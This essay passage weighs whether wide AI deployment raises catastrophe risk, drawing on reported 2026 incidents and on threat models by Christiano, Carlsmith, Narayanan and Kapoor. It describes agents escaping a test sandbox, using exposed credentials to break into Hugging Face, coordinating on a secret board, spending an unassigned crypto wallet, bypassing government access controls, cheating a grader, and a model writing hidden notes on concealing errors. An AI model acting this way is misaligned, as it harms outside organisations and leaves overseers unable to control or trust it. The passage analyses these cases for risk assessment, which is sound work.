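There is some evidence about whether AI agents would misuse what they can reach. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards off, in a sandbox meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's technical report says the agents got onto the internet through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. There they found login credentials that other people had left exposed. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to solve their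 test problems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and concedes that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

The agents got out through a connection that OpenAI had given them for ordinary work, much as Stuxnet reached Natanz through contractors. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents also coordinated over a secret message board, which is the focus of the outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk.

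OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned." In another, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website, although the question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks that training may have taught OpenAI's agents to cheat, because an automated grader rewards cheating that it doesn't detect.

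These cases support the "could" in the fifth premise better than the "would." In both the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, the agents broke rules to finish a task people had given them, and there is no sign that they had any other goal. AI researchers would still call that misalignment, and an agent doesn't have to be hostile to damage a pump that is in its way. But a catastrophe would probably require sustained effort toward an aim that people oppose, concealed for as long as necessary. The closest evidence is Martin's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote itself hidden notes about concealing errors from users while it was still in development. Concealing errors is a bad sign, but it is very different from planning a takeover.

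It is also hard to say how common such behavior is. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes OpenAI's warning that its reports don't show this. Anthropic has better figures for its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes its search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases of Claude getting into other organizations' real systems, or about one in 47,000. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found no other cases as serious. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude was doing what the test asked,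 so these cases are closer to accidents than to disobedience.

A 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable behavior but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The researchers found that models' errors varied more from one attempt to the next on harder tasks. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that the method needs tasks with a known right answer, so it can't show how a model behaves in open-ended work. The objection is fair, and the agents at Hugging Face did pursue one kind of goal together for days. If the Anthropic paper is still right, a catastrophe is less likely, because inconsistent errors seldom add up to a plan, but agents connected to machinery could still cause accidents.

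The most direct assessment of present models is partly reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

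Limited capability is a poor safeguard when capability is growing quickly. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Small utilities were similarly protected for years because intruders didn't know what to do with a control system.

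### Whether deployment lowers the bar

If all five premises held, wide deployment would make it easier for a misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe. But there is a serious case that wide deployment would make it harder.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think an AI will have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone lets it run something important, so its failures should show up while they do little harm. They treat misalignment much like accidents and misuse, as a problem to manage with limited permissions, monitoring and backups, and they think wide deployment gives people practice at managing it.

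Industrial history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organizations change slowly, since 30-year-old controllers are hard to replace, but it doesn't support the idea that access comes only after a careful trial. A contractor can connect a pump to the internet in an afternoon without asking anyone, and strangers could find more than 85,000 OpenClaw control panels three months after the first ones appeared. Those panels were mostly on enthusiasts' computers rather than in power stations, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the systems that matter most.

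Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects the danger to grow with deployment. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he suggests that training could produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as that is useful to them. Society would come to depend on these systems, and a shock such as a war or serious cyberattack could then set off a series of automation failures from which people couldn't recover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes strong incentives to deploy misaligned systems among the six premises of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He multiplied his probabilities for the premises to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

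The two sides disagree mainly about whether good behavior in small matters predicts good behavior in large ones. It does for a pump controller, because the controller can't detect whether it is on a test bench or running a city's water supply. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Christiano thinks a clean record could come from either a safe system or a dangerous one that is waiting for a chance to do harm. The history of pumps and cameras can't settle this, because earlier machines had no goals that would lead them to behave differently when watched.

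The most dangerous connections may be inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If the greatest danger is there, the number of mailboxes and pumps that other companies connect to AI matters less. The Hugging Face incident fits this view, because a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. But once those agents were on the internet, they relied on credentials that strangers had left exposed, so other people's security still affected how far they got.
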